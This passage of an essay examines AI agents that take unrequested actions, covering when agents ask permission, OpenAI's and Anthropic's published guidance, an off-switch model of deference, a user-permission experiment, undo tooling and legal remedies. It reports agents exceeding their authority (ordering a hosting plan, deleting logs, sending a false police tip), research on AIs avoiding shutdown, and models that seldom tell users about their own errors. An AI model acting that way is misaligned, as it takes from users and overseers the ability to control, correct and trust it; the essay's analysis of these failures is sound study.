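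But an agent that can decide an order doesn't apply is dangerous, as the Replit case showed. An exception for stopping an active leak of other people's data is defensible if it allows only steps the user can easily reverse. It would have been better still for the agent to ask her, before she went to bed, what it could shut down in an emergency.

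## When an AI should ask first, and what a user's approval shows

An agent that asked about everything would be of little use, so the companies that build agents have to tell them when to ask. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish the guidance they give their models.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in September 2025 the company added two principles for agents to its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The first compares an agent to a consultant whose contract lists the work to be done. The agent may act only where the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to the actions, the intermediate goals and the costs. Under the second, which covers side effects, agents should minimize irreversible actions, disclose them, and prefer approaches that are reversible and cause little disruption. In the next version, OpenAI (2025)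 presented control of side effects as one way to limit the damage when a model makes a mistake.

An agent that followed these principles would have told the shop owner about the $90 hosting plan before ordering it. But "implicit" agreement is as hard to judge here as it is in agency law, and OpenAI doesn't want agents to ask about every detail. Under OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, agents should fill in what an instruction leaves out while being careful about real-world effects. It also excludes the most ambitious kind of unrequested help, in which a model would pursue OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting humanity on its own initiative.

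OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. GPT should now check with the user when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection, or when it sees an opportunity they might want. It may point out that someone could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". This is close to Enoch's point that hypothetical consent cannot give a person the final say. GPT should also flag its disagreements, and it may not delegate a forbidden step to get around a prohibition.

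Mowshowitz regrets that a user can now explicitly set aside the rule on side effects, which used to be at the "root" level that nobody can override in a conversation. The change seems reasonable for the user's own files, since people may take risks with their own property. But a user's permission would be a poor reason to ignore side effects on strangers, who haven't agreed to them, so the Spec's other rules on harm have to protect them. A separate rule, still at root level, requires GPT to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. A rule like that might have stopped Claude from sending its false murder tip to the Philadelphia police.

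*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic trains Claude on, relies more on an ideal of professional conduct. Under it, Claude should stay within what it has been asked and authorised to do, and should flag a mistaken plan while leaving the decision to the person in charge. For example, while fixing one bug, Claude should point out any others it notices, but it need not fix them. If the user wants a repair that Claude thinks is poor, Claude can object but should then do it the user's way.

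The constitution also says that because waiting for a human can take a lot of time on a long job, Claude should look for ways to put a question to a human, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse, while it keeps working. It adds that a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. On that advice, the website agent should certainly have stopped before it deleted the logs.

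Claude must sometimes hold back even when acting could help the public. If it comes across serious wrongdoing, it may object, ask for more authority or refuse to continue. But for now, Anthropic wants it to rule out reporting the wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, partly because the company doesn't yet trust its judgement about when to do so.

Both companies would probably want the website agent to explain why the site is slow, mention the faster plan and wait. Their approaches differ more. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character. A user could more easily check whether an agent kept to an agreed list of actions and costs than whether it behaved like an ideal professional, but the professional standard is likely to be more useful in situations that nobody listed. Neither document guarantees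 how a model will behave. In Lim and Neo's tests, one of OpenAI's models sometimes treated a question as permission to change files.

### A rule for when to ask

Neither company gives a numerical threshold for when a question is worth the interruption, but four variables can describe the trade-off. Let *p* be the chance that the user wants the action, *h* the loss if the AI takes the action and they do not want it, *c* the loss from interrupting them to ask, and *q* the chance that they approve an action they do not want.

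An agent that acts without asking causes an average loss of (1 − *p*)*h*. An agent that asks always costs the user *c*, and it still does the damage whenever the user approves something unwanted, so its average loss is *c* + (1 − *p*)*qh*. Asking is therefore better when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*h* > *c*.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the shop owner would be happy to lose the old logs, which would cost $250 to rebuild. The owner approves 60% of the things they don't want, and answering takes $2 of their time. Asking prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.4 × $250, or $10, which is more than $2, so the agent should ask even though it is probably right and the owner's answer is unreliable. With these figures, asking is worthwhile unless the agent is more than 98% sure.

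An action that is easy to reverse has a lower *h*. If the owner could return to the old hosting plan at once and lose only $5, the left side would fall to 20 cents, and the agent should go ahead. But this assumes that the owner notices the change. If there is a one in four chance that they overlook it for six months and pay $540, the average loss is about $139. The left side is then $5.55, and the agent should ask first.

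The rule compares asking with acting, but an agent can also do neither. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that a traveller wants a $25 airport lounge pass. A traveller who wants it would gain a net $10, and one who doesn't would lose the whole $25. Buying it unasked loses $14.50 on average. If asking costs 10 cents and *q* is again 60%, asking loses $7.60 on average, which is better than buying but worse than doing neither. People buy things on offer that they would not have gone looking for, which is much the same reason shops put chocolate next to the till.

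Users may also refuse help that they would have wanted, and the rule ignores this. Adding the lost benefit to *c* would correct it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues, presents the best-known version of the idea that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer to people. It describes a robot that wants whatever its human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

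If *U* is the value of the action to the human, and E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible, then

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, because a rational human will permit the action only when it is good for them. The right side is the best the robot can do by deciding alone. Suppose a change has a 90% chance of being worth $40 to the human and a 10% chance of costing them $250. Acting is worth $11 on average and switching off is worth nothing, but waiting is worth $36 on average because the human blocks the bad case. The asking rule gives the same $25 difference between waiting and acting when *q* and *c* are both zero.

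Those two zeros are strong assumptions, since they mean that the human in the basic game never makes a mistake and that the question costs nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that the robot has less reason to wait when the human does make mistakes. With *q* at 60% and *c* at $2, waiting is worth $19 in the example, only $8 more than acting.

Most criticism concerns the robot's uncertainty. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that if designers make an error in a robot's beliefs about human values, the robot can become confident of the wrong thing and ignore the switch. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the uncertainty runs out, because a machine has no further reason to obey people once it has learned all it expects to learn from them.

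A later paper, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani and colleagues, models a machine that has information the human lacks. The machine may then do better by avoiding shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational. AI agents often have information their users lack. The website agent has read the server's settings, and might expect the owner to refuse the faster plan out of ignorance. The natural answer is to tell the owner what the agent has found, although a short prompt cannot convey everything.

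OpenAI's Spec avoids some of these problems by requiring GPT to support correction and shutdown, whatever it has worked out about the user's wishes.

In both the game and the asking rule, the human's answer matters only as evidence of what would be good for them. Someone who thinks that acting without consent is wrong in itself will find this inadequate. As *p* approaches 1, the left side of the rule approaches zero, so an agent that is 99.9% sure about the logs would save only 10 cents by asking. But Anna Mohr's surgeon would have needed her permission to operate on her left ear even if he had been sure she would give it.

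One way to represent this view is to add a term, *w*, for the wrong of acting without authority, so that an agent should ask when (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*h* + *w* > *c*. This term might be small for a hosting plan and enormous for surgery, but it doesn't shrink as the agent becomes more confident. A stricter version would require the agent to ask whenever it can, rather than putting a number on the wrong. Similarly, under the European model rules, helpers who could easily have enquired have no reasonable ground for acting. Under either version, actions within the agent's implied authority, such as reading the website's settings, would need no further consent.

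### An experiment with three permission systems

The coding product that stops to ask overstepped much less often than its rivals, but asking protects users only if they refuse what they don't want. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether they do. In August 2026, 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were required by the day's tasks and seven were unrequested.

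Participants used one of three permission systems. In the first group, people approved or denied every action. In the second, an AI reviewer let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. In the third, people set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and looking at private information.

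People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection, blocking 39.6% of unrequested actions, compared with 53.9% for those with the AI reviewer and 59.6% for those who approved each action. After adjustment, rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between rule-writers and the AI reviewer's group was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

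Only 35 people wrote rules, and some of them joined after the random assignment had ended. The gap between rule-writers and those who approved each action was still 25 points among the 94 people from the original randomised group, so the late recruits did not create it.

The rules were weak because most of them only required the assistant to ask. Rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the assistant asked, they usually agreed. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, 133 had the user's approval and 15 ran automatically. The table shows how often people approved each unrequested action when asked.

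| Unrequested action | Approved each action | AI reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
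| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Writing rules cut the number of questions from 18 to about 11 per person, but did not reliably save time, because people had to write the rules first. The participants also did not notice that they had less protection, since all three groups felt about equally in control.

A working product would have a further weakness because it would have to classify thousands of tools automatically, whereas Yan assigned the actions to categories by hand. When Yan tested an AI classifier with simulated "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked.

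### Welcome help or careless approval

Perhaps people approved the extra actions because they liked them. They were clearly paying some attention, since nearly everyone approved the call to the airport and far fewer wanted a public post about the trip. The call is also a doubtful example of overreach. A human assistant who called to confirm a flight before a 6 a.m. taxi ride would seem conscientious, and might well have had implied authority to do so.

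The differences between the groups are harder to explain this way. Everyone saw the same descriptions of the same actions, so the groups should have had similar approval rates if approval only reflected what people wanted. Excluding the airport call, people who decided on each action approved 32% of the unrequested actions, while rule-writers approved 61%.

Part of that gap comes from who was asked. Rule-writers who had chosen "never" got no prompt, so the people left to answer were probably more willing to agree. But this cannot explain the whole gap. When actions that a rule blocked or allowed automatically are included, 60% of unrequested actions ran in the rule-writers' group, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each one. The permission system therefore seems to have produced some of the approvals. People who had asked the assistant to check with them may have felt that being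 asked was protection enough, though Yan's data cannot confirm this.

Some people also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, participants had said whether an assistant should do certain things automatically, ask first, or never do them. Rule-writers later received 56 prompts about unrequested actions they had marked "never", and they approved 24. They may have reconsidered once they saw a particular case.

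The wording may also have affected the answers. The earlier questions stated that the user had not asked for the action. One, for example, described an assistant that looks through financial accounts "which you didn't ask it to open". The prompts during the day left this out, so participants had to remember what they had asked for. An easy improvement would be to add "You did not ask for this" to the prompt and see whether approvals fall.

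The money and messages were imaginary, and people may give up $25 more easily when it isn't theirs. The approval rates are therefore a poor guide to what people would approve in real life, but this was true for all three groups, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. The airport call was probably welcome. The approvals for reading bank records and private messages seem much less carefully considered, particularly among the rule-writers.

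If the earlier "never" answers reflect what people really wanted, then *q* was about 43%, or 24 out of 56. Using that figure in the deleted-logs example raises the value of asking from $10 to about $14. Rule-writers spent about nine seconds on each question, which is worth less than 8 cents to someone who values their time at $30 an hour, though an interruption in the middle of other work costs more. Even so, asking is useful, because people with the best of the three systems still stopped most of the unrequested actions.

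These figures could get worse with use because of consent fatigue, the tendency to stop reading permission requests when there are too many of them. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American would need about 201 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, which helps explain why people don't. Fatigue probably doesn't explain Yan's result, because the rule-writers saw fewer prompts than the group that approved every action. But the session lasted only about 11 minutes, and someone who uses an agent every day may answer thousands of prompts a year.

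If fatigue raises *q* to 95%, asking about the logs saves only $1.25 and costs $2, so the rule favours going ahead without asking. It would be perverse for a company to wear out its customers with questions and then treat their inattention as a reason to stop consulting them. Asking fewer, better questions would keep *q* down, and the AI can usually skip an optional action that isn't worth a careful question.

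Yan suggests letting users build narrower rules from their repeated decisions, such as a rule that allows messages to one familiar person but still has the AI ask about new recipients. Another suggestion is to let reversible actions go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels. This saves effort, but it treats silence as permission, which European law does not allow for unsolicited goods and services.

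### Whether approval counts as acceptance

A careless click is often enough to bind a user legally, because courts generally judge agreement by what a person's conduct would convey to a reasonable observer. In *L'Estrange v Graucob*, an English case from 1934, a café owner signed an order for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, and the court held her to its terms. Consumer law has since softened that result, but a user who clicks "Allow" on $12 of travel insurance will usually owe the $12, because the approval in effect turns an unrequested purchase into a requested one.

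A user's approval covers only what the prompt disclosed. If a prompt mentions the price of insurance but not the agent's own usage charge, clicking "Allow" is not free acceptance of that charge. Someone who lets an agent read their bank transactions to plan a budget has not agreed to let the company keep them for advertising. European data protection law requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box does not qualify. An active click is better evidence of consent, but if the prompt is vague, that consent may still not be specific or informed.

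In their 1986 book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished consent that satisfies an institution's rules from consent in which a person understands what is proposed and intentionally authorises it, free from control by others. Moral acceptance requires the second kind, but a hurried click can satisfy only a company's rules. A company that knows its customers often approve things they had earlier ruled out has less excuse for treating every click as a considered choice.

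People can, however, sensibly decide not to think hard about small matters. A busy traveller who trusts an assistant with anything under $15 has made a real decision about what deserves their attention, and it would be fussy to call the insurance an imposition. Permanently deleting a record or opening private correspondence calls for more care, because a mistake may be impossible to undo. The prompt for such an action should at least make clear that the user didn't ask for it and explain what they could lose.

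Even a user who approves carefully cannot give permission for what belongs to other people. The assistant in Yan's experiment offered to read private messages, some of which friends had written. The traveller also had a roommate, and a burglar could learn from a public post about the trip that one of the home's two residents was away.

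## Reversal and compensation after an unrequested action

An agent may act without asking, or a user may click "Allow" and regret it. The shop owner in the website example then has a $90 hosting plan they never ordered and has lost the old logs. They will probably want reversal, which means restoring things to how they were before the agent acted, and money for whatever can't be restored.

### How software undoes an action

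Developers undo most changes to code with version control, which keeps every saved version of a file. For a whole machine, they can use a snapshot, a copy of its files and running programs at one moment. Neither method can undo a change on somebody else's computer, such as a hotel booking. For that, the agent needs a compensating action, a new step that cancels the effect of an earlier one.

Compensating actions are older than AI agents. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky agent actions, credits the "saga" pattern that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. A saga splits a long job into short steps and pairs each with a step that cancels it. If a program books a hotel and then a car, and the trip falls through, it cancels the car first and then the hotel. SagaLLM, a recent system for AI agents, prepares the cancelling steps while it plans the job.

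*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines snapshots with compensating actions. It takes snapshots of the agent's own workspace. When the agent changes a remote database, it saves the old rows and records which new ones the agent added. To roll back, it works backwards from the latest change, restoring old rows and deleting new ones, and then restores the workspace. It rejects any request that it could not undo. In tests, this added only 1% to 3% to the time a task took, so speed is a poor reason for leaving it out. But the prototype can undo remote changes only in databases, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data.

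*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works provided any way to roll back. Even fewer could undo an effect outside the system, such as a payment.

### What can be put back

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have with each. The table gives an everyday example of each class.

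| Class | What the agent can put back | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing has changed | Reading a website's settings | Act |
| Restorable | The exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | An acceptable equivalent, at a limited and known cost | Making a booking that has a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or keep to an agreed budget |
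| Hard to recover | Whatever another person or open-ended work can restore | Changing who has access to an account | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Nothing | Sending private information to an outsider | Never act alone |

An action is restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The last condition excludes email. An agent can delete a message from a shared channel, but the people who read it still know what it said. The sender can correct or explain the message, but that may also be unwelcome, since an apology to Rob Pike, for example, would have been another unrequested email.

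The shop's new hosting plan is compensable because the owner can switch back and lose at most a month's fee. The logs are hard to recover because rebuilding them takes $250 of work. Any original entries missing from the rebuilt logs are an irreversible loss.

Waghmare and Sufi's draft register covers 536 tools that agents can use. They classify 203 of these as having some effect, and 115 of the 203 as irreversible. These labels are open to dispute, since when Sufi rated 148 of the tools with AI help, 73 ratings differed from the register, and 67 of those were more severe. Whether an action can be reversed also depends on the circumstances. In the pair's browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

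Before an agent can undo an action, it has to know whether the action happened. Suppose a $1,200 payment goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. An agent that assumes the payment failed and tries again charges the customer twice. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) staged failures like this with two small open-weight models. The agents completed 83.5% of the runs without a failure, but when the confirmation went missing, they succeeded in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle.

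Agents that simply retried caused a duplicate in 53.3% of trials. Labelling the requests prevented every duplicate on three services that could recognise a repeated request by its label and ignore it. A payment company can therefore prevent some of the damage from an agent's mistakes.

### How well agents repair their own mistakes

An undo system is useful only if somebody notices the mistake. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made while attempting test tasks. In one, an agent turned on roaming for the wrong phone line. They then started 12 models from just after each error. To recover fully, a model had to fix the error, finish the task and leave protected data intact. If the task involved a user, the model also had to tell the user what had gone wrong.

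The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, recovered fully in 16% of its runs without help and in 27% with a repair plan. Across all models, the rates were 2% and 5%. Some failures were unavoidable because 15 of the errors had no possible fix. The researchers could not establish whether another 57 were fixable.

Results are poor even for errors with a known fix. In one set of tasks, the errors most like unrequested actions were unwanted changes to things outside the request. The models corrected these in one of 156 runs without help and in 57 with a plan. They did worse with deleted records in another set of tasks, restoring them in two of 60 runs even with a plan. An owner who tells an agent to bring back the missing logs therefore has little reason to expect success.

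Most of the models also rarely told the user about the error, and a user who doesn't know about a change can't ask for its reversal. In telecom and banking tasks, GPT-6.1-sol told the user in 74% of the runs in which it had no repair plan. No other model did so in more than 6%, even when the researchers had told it where the error was.

Waiting does not always make an error harder to repair. For nine errors, Dokme and colleagues could identify exactly when a fix became impossible. Each time, it was when the agent took the mistaken action, so only prevention would have helped. Another 14 errors were still fixable when the agent finished its work.

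### An undo nobody asked for

Reversal also changes the recipient's affairs, so it can be a second unrequested intervention. Suppose the AI company discovers its agent's mistake two weeks after moving a shop's website and restores the old site from a snapshot. The restoration erases the 40 products the owner has added and the 25 orders the shop has taken since the move, which may harm the shop more than the move did.

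Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small text files that someone else had edited after the agent. Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight tests. A method that compared the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's when the two were in different paragraphs. When both had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In the version-control system Git, a common undo command removed a colleague's later change from the project's current version and left the agent's mistake in place.

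*EvoUndo* (2026) reports the same problem with using snapshots to undo changes to the software around an agent. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 tests, each of which required the system to undo one change and keep a later one. This failure was inevitable because restoring a full snapshot discards everything that came after it, but a company in a hurry may well use one anyway.

The recipient should normally decide whether to reverse a change. Guo and colleagues let the user, the agent or the software that runs the agent start a rollback, which is convenient but doesn't establish who should decide. An agent that notices its mistake within seconds, before anybody has seen or used the result, can reasonably undo it and report what it did. Dokme and colleagues accept this as a full recovery because the fix returns the user's own data to its earlier state and asking takes time. Once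 the owner has started work on the new site, the agent should ask before reversing the change.

An agent would find it hard to guess which repair a person would prefer. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked people to compare plans for repairing damage that an agent had done. Two people rated each of 130 pairs of plans, and their agreement was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People generally preferred quick, narrow repairs to thorough ones. They also cared whether a plan caused new harm and whether it respected the user's choices, and those choices mattered more to them in sensitive settings such as mental health support.

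An agent sometimes should not wait for the user before undoing an action that could harm other people. In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, an agent has posted a file of sensitive employee information in a company's public channel instead of the accounting team's private one. The employees have the most to lose, and more people can read the file the longer it stays up. The agent should take the message down at once and then tell the people affected. In the researchers' example, it did roughly this and also checked who still had access to the file.

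### Who pays, and what reliance changes

When an AI agent makes a change that people never asked for, the company that provides the agent should pay to undo it. Customers could easily be charged instead, because the repair uses computing that the company can bill. On errors with a known fix, and with a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol needed 21 steps for each full recovery, counting failed attempts, while Meta's older Llama-3.3-70B needed 415. At 10 cents a step, those recoveries would cost $2.10 and $41.50, so customers with the less efficient agent would pay about 20 times as much to have its mistakes corrected.

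Refunds have to cover the original work too. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent has learned, which its operator can always roll back, from what it has done to the world, which is only partly reversible. The paper leaves out the time and tokens already spent because they are gone whatever the agent does next. That makes sense for planning the agent's next move, but the company can easily reverse the shop owner's $60 charge for extra work by returning the money.

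Li and colleagues worry that better repair tools could make companies less careful about prevention. Charging the company for repairs would reduce that temptation.

Reversal gets harder once people have relied on the change. English law has a defence called change of position, which the House of Lords recognised in *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991). It reduces what a recipient must give back if their circumstances have changed because of the gain. Suppose an agent mistakenly obtains a $300 refund from a shop for its user, who in good faith spends $200 of it on a weekend away that they would not otherwise have taken. The shop could recover only $100.

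The defence applies to claims for restitution, so extending it to the reversal of an agent's work is an inference. If the shop owner has spent $500 on leaflets for a feature that works only on the faster site, the AI company should give notice and offer a choice before removing that site, and it should pay for the wasted printing if the old site has to come back. An owner who ordered the leaflets after learning that the site was about to change back would have a much weaker claim. Customers may also have relied on the new site, and reversal should not cancel their orders.

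### When a benefit reduces damages

If reversal is incomplete, the recipient may claim damages, and the intervener may answer that the same action also did some good. Lawyers call a reduction for such a benefit an offset. The usual American rule, in section 920 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1979), is that a benefit reduces damages only if it went to the same legally protected interest that the wrongful act harmed, such as a person's reputation or freedom from pain, and only "to the extent that this is equitable".

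*Offsetting Benefits* (Porat and Posner, 2014) reviews how courts apply the rule that a benefit from a wrong can reduce the damages for it. In one of the *Restatement*'s examples, a patient allows a surgeon to examine an ear but not to operate. The surgeon operates anyway, which hurts but saves the patient from worse pain later. The operation is still a wrong, but the pain it prevented reduces the damages for the pain it caused. In Anna Mohr's case, the Minnesota court also said the jury should consider the benefit of her ear operation when setting damages.

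*Read v Webster*, a Vermont case from 1921, had the opposite result. The defendant had flooded the plaintiff's land, the water froze, and the plaintiff cut and sold the ice. The court refused to deduct the profit from the damages. The usual reason for such decisions is that wrongdoers should not be able to force a benefit on someone and then use it to reduce what they owe. But in another of the *Restatement*'s examples, a trespasser digs a channel that ruins the crops in its path and drains the rest of the farm, and the rise in the farm's value does reduce the damages. It isn't obvious why the drainage benefits the same interest that was harmed and the ice does not, and Porat and Posner doubt that courts can draw this line reliably.

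Porat and Posner also discuss a careless driver who injures a woman's leg as she travels to the airport. She misses her flight, and the plane crashes. Lawyers agree that the driver must still pay for the injury, but they disagree about why. Porat and Posner argue that he must pay because road accidents do not make people more likely to escape plane crashes. The same injury could just as easily have made her miss a safe flight and catch a doomed one. The driver would not have been liable for her death in that case, so her survival should not reduce what he owes.

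The *Restatement* makes an exception when the harm and the benefit are both financial. Suppose somebody falsely says that a surgeon belongs to a secret society. The surgeon loses patients, but the publicity brings crowds to his paid lectures, and the profits from those lectures reduce his damages. Porat and Posner say the extent of this exception is unclear. That makes it hard to apply to a website.

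### A harm of 100 and a benefit of 80

Porat and Posner think the same-interest rule is a mistake. If an act costs its victim 100, also brings her 80, and affects nobody else, they would generally make the wrongdoer pay only the net loss of 20. Damages of 100 would leave the victim better off than before the act and discourage activities that do nearly as much good as harm.

They allow an offset only if the benefit did not come at a third party's expense and the wrongful act made the benefit more likely. The doomed flight fails the second condition. Courts should then ask whether an offset would discourage victims from trying to improve their situation, whether the benefit is too hard to measure, and whether it came with another harm for which the victim gets no compensation. A forest ranger who takes a better-paid desk job after an injury may miss working outdoors. If a court can't compensate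 him for that, it should not deduct his higher salary.

An offset can also reward carelessness. People who confer an unrequested benefit without doing harm usually can't charge for it. If those who do harm could deduct the benefit from the damages they owe, they would get credit for something that careful people must provide for free. Because of problems like these, Porat and Posner conclude that courts are often right to be reluctant to allow offsets, although they think courts should allow them in some cases where they now refuse.

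An unrequested action may also harm one person and benefit another. Suppose an agent clears space on a shared drive by deleting a designer's drafts, which costs her $100 and saves a colleague $80 in storage fees. Courts would usually make the wrongdoer pay the designer in full and let the colleague keep the $80. Porat and Posner would consider having the wrongdoer either pay $100 and recover $80 from the colleague, or pay $20 and leave the designer to recover the rest from the colleague. Both alternatives would make the colleague pay for a benefit they didn't request. The agent could have asked before deleting anything, so the present rule seems better here.

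### The extra sales and the lost logs

Under section 920, whether the $400 rise in monthly sales reduces the shop owner's claim for the $250 logs depends largely on how a court describes what the agent did.

If the court treats the whole job as one wrongful act, the company may be able to deduct the shop's gain, since the harm and the gain are both financial. But the gain is smaller than the $400 in extra monthly sales. At a 30% margin, those sales earn the shop $120 a month, or $30 after the hosting fee. If the owner discovers the change after one month, the claim would fall from $250 to $220. If the whole $400 were profit, the gain would be $310 and the claim would disappear. At a 20% margin, the shop would lose $10 a month and the company would have nothing to deduct.

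Once the owner knows about the faster plan, keeping it is the owner's decision, and any later profit is a return on the owner's own $90. The company therefore shouldn't count later months, even though gains of $30 a month would cover the cost of the logs by the ninth month.

If the court treats the move and the deletion as separate acts, the owner recovers the full $250, less any storage costs the deletion saved. It may have saved $2 a month. The agent could have moved the site and kept the logs, and deleting them brought in no customers. It is better to describe the acts as separate, because a company should not be able to reduce a claim by having its agent do something useful in the same session.

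If the owner instead asks for the first month's $90 hosting fee back, the company can fairly reply that the hosting produced $120 of profit from extra sales. The fee paid for the faster site that earned this profit, so the cost and the benefit should be considered together.

Even if the job counts as one act, Porat and Posner's tests do little to help the company. Some of the extra sales may have come from a rival shop, in which case the owner's gain is partly someone else's loss. An owner who expected a deduction might switch the faster plan off until the claim was settled. The busier shop may also have taken up several of the owner's evenings, which will not be compensated. Porat and Posner's general case for offsets assumes that the parties could not have bargained beforehand, as strangers in a road accident cannot, but the agent was already talking with the owner and could have raised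 the matter first.

Assuming again that the whole $400 is profit, a full offset would also leave the company with no financial reason to prefer a careful agent. The company earns nothing when its agent moves the site and keeps the logs, because the owner didn't ask for the move, and with the offset it would lose nothing when the agent destroys them.

### Remedies that exist now

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. An agent that deletes the only copies of someone's family photographs while tidying a folder could well be defective by that standard.

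The directive expressly covers the destruction or corruption of data, and the manufacturer cannot exclude its liability by contract. But a person who can restore the photographs from a backup at no cost may have no financial loss to claim. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, even if it is also used privately, whereas it excludes physical property only if it is used exclusively for work. If a defective product ruined a laptop that a teacher used both at school and at home, the teacher could claim for the laptop but not for the lesson plans on it.

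The shop owner therefore gets no compensation for the logs, because they were business records. Even a private user could not recover the $90 hosting fee or the $60 usage charge under the directive, because it does not cover purely financial loss. Systems on sale before the deadline mostly stay under the older rules, but a substantial later update can bring them under the new ones.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing over someone's fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, after governments and the European Parliament failed to agree. Claimants now depend on each country's ordinary law of negligence, and may have to prove what happened inside a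 system they cannot inspect.

European law also gives people rights over some automated decisions about them. Suppose a bank's AI cuts a customer's overdraft limit from €1,000 to €200 to keep her out of debt, and her rent payment bounces. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The bank may still make such decisions in some circumstances, such as when a contract requires them or the customer has explicitly consented. In those two cases, she can give her side, contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. If the bank broke the GDPR, she can also claim compensation, including for distress.

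Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision, and of the AI system's part in it, when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. An explanation may help the customer challenge the lower limit, but it does not restore the limit or pay the rent. The EU has also postponed the Act's main rules for these systems until December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect before then. Neither article helps the shop owner much, because moving a website is not a decision about a person.

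The owner's best claim is probably for breach of contract, but software contracts usually limit what a customer can recover. A typical clause caps damages at the fees from the previous 12 months. An owner who had paid $20 a month could recover at most $240, which is less than the cost of the logs alone. Many contracts also exclude lost data and lost profits. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms, especially against consumers or when a company has behaved very badly, but business customers get less protection.

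An American owner might try to avoid the cap by suing for negligence. Porat and Posner describe the main obstacle, a rule that generally prevents people from recovering purely financial losses caused by negligence. The hosting fee is that kind of loss. The logs might count as damaged property, but courts do not all treat data that way. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but this does not create a new right to payment.

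### Losses that nobody covers

The shop's logs are one example of a wider gap in compensation. If an agent destroys years of a sole trader's business records, the trader can get nothing under the new European directive and have a contract that excludes lost data. Someone who keeps personal and business files in the same folder may be able to claim for only some of them.

Most losses are too small to sue over, because the user usually loses only some time, as in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. If a million users each spent 15 minutes removing unrequested changes, at $30 an hour they would lose $7.50 each, or $7.5 million in total. A company could deal with much of this by automatically refunding the usage charge when a user reverses a change they never requested. Some people would copy the useful parts before undoing the change, but the company would also learn how much of its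 agents' extra work its customers did not want.

A company has no usage charge to refund to strangers. The liability cap in its terms does not bind them, because they never agreed to it, but that helps only if they have a claim. A court is unlikely to award compensation to the Philadelphia police for the work a false tip caused them, or to Rob Pike for his annoyance at an email.
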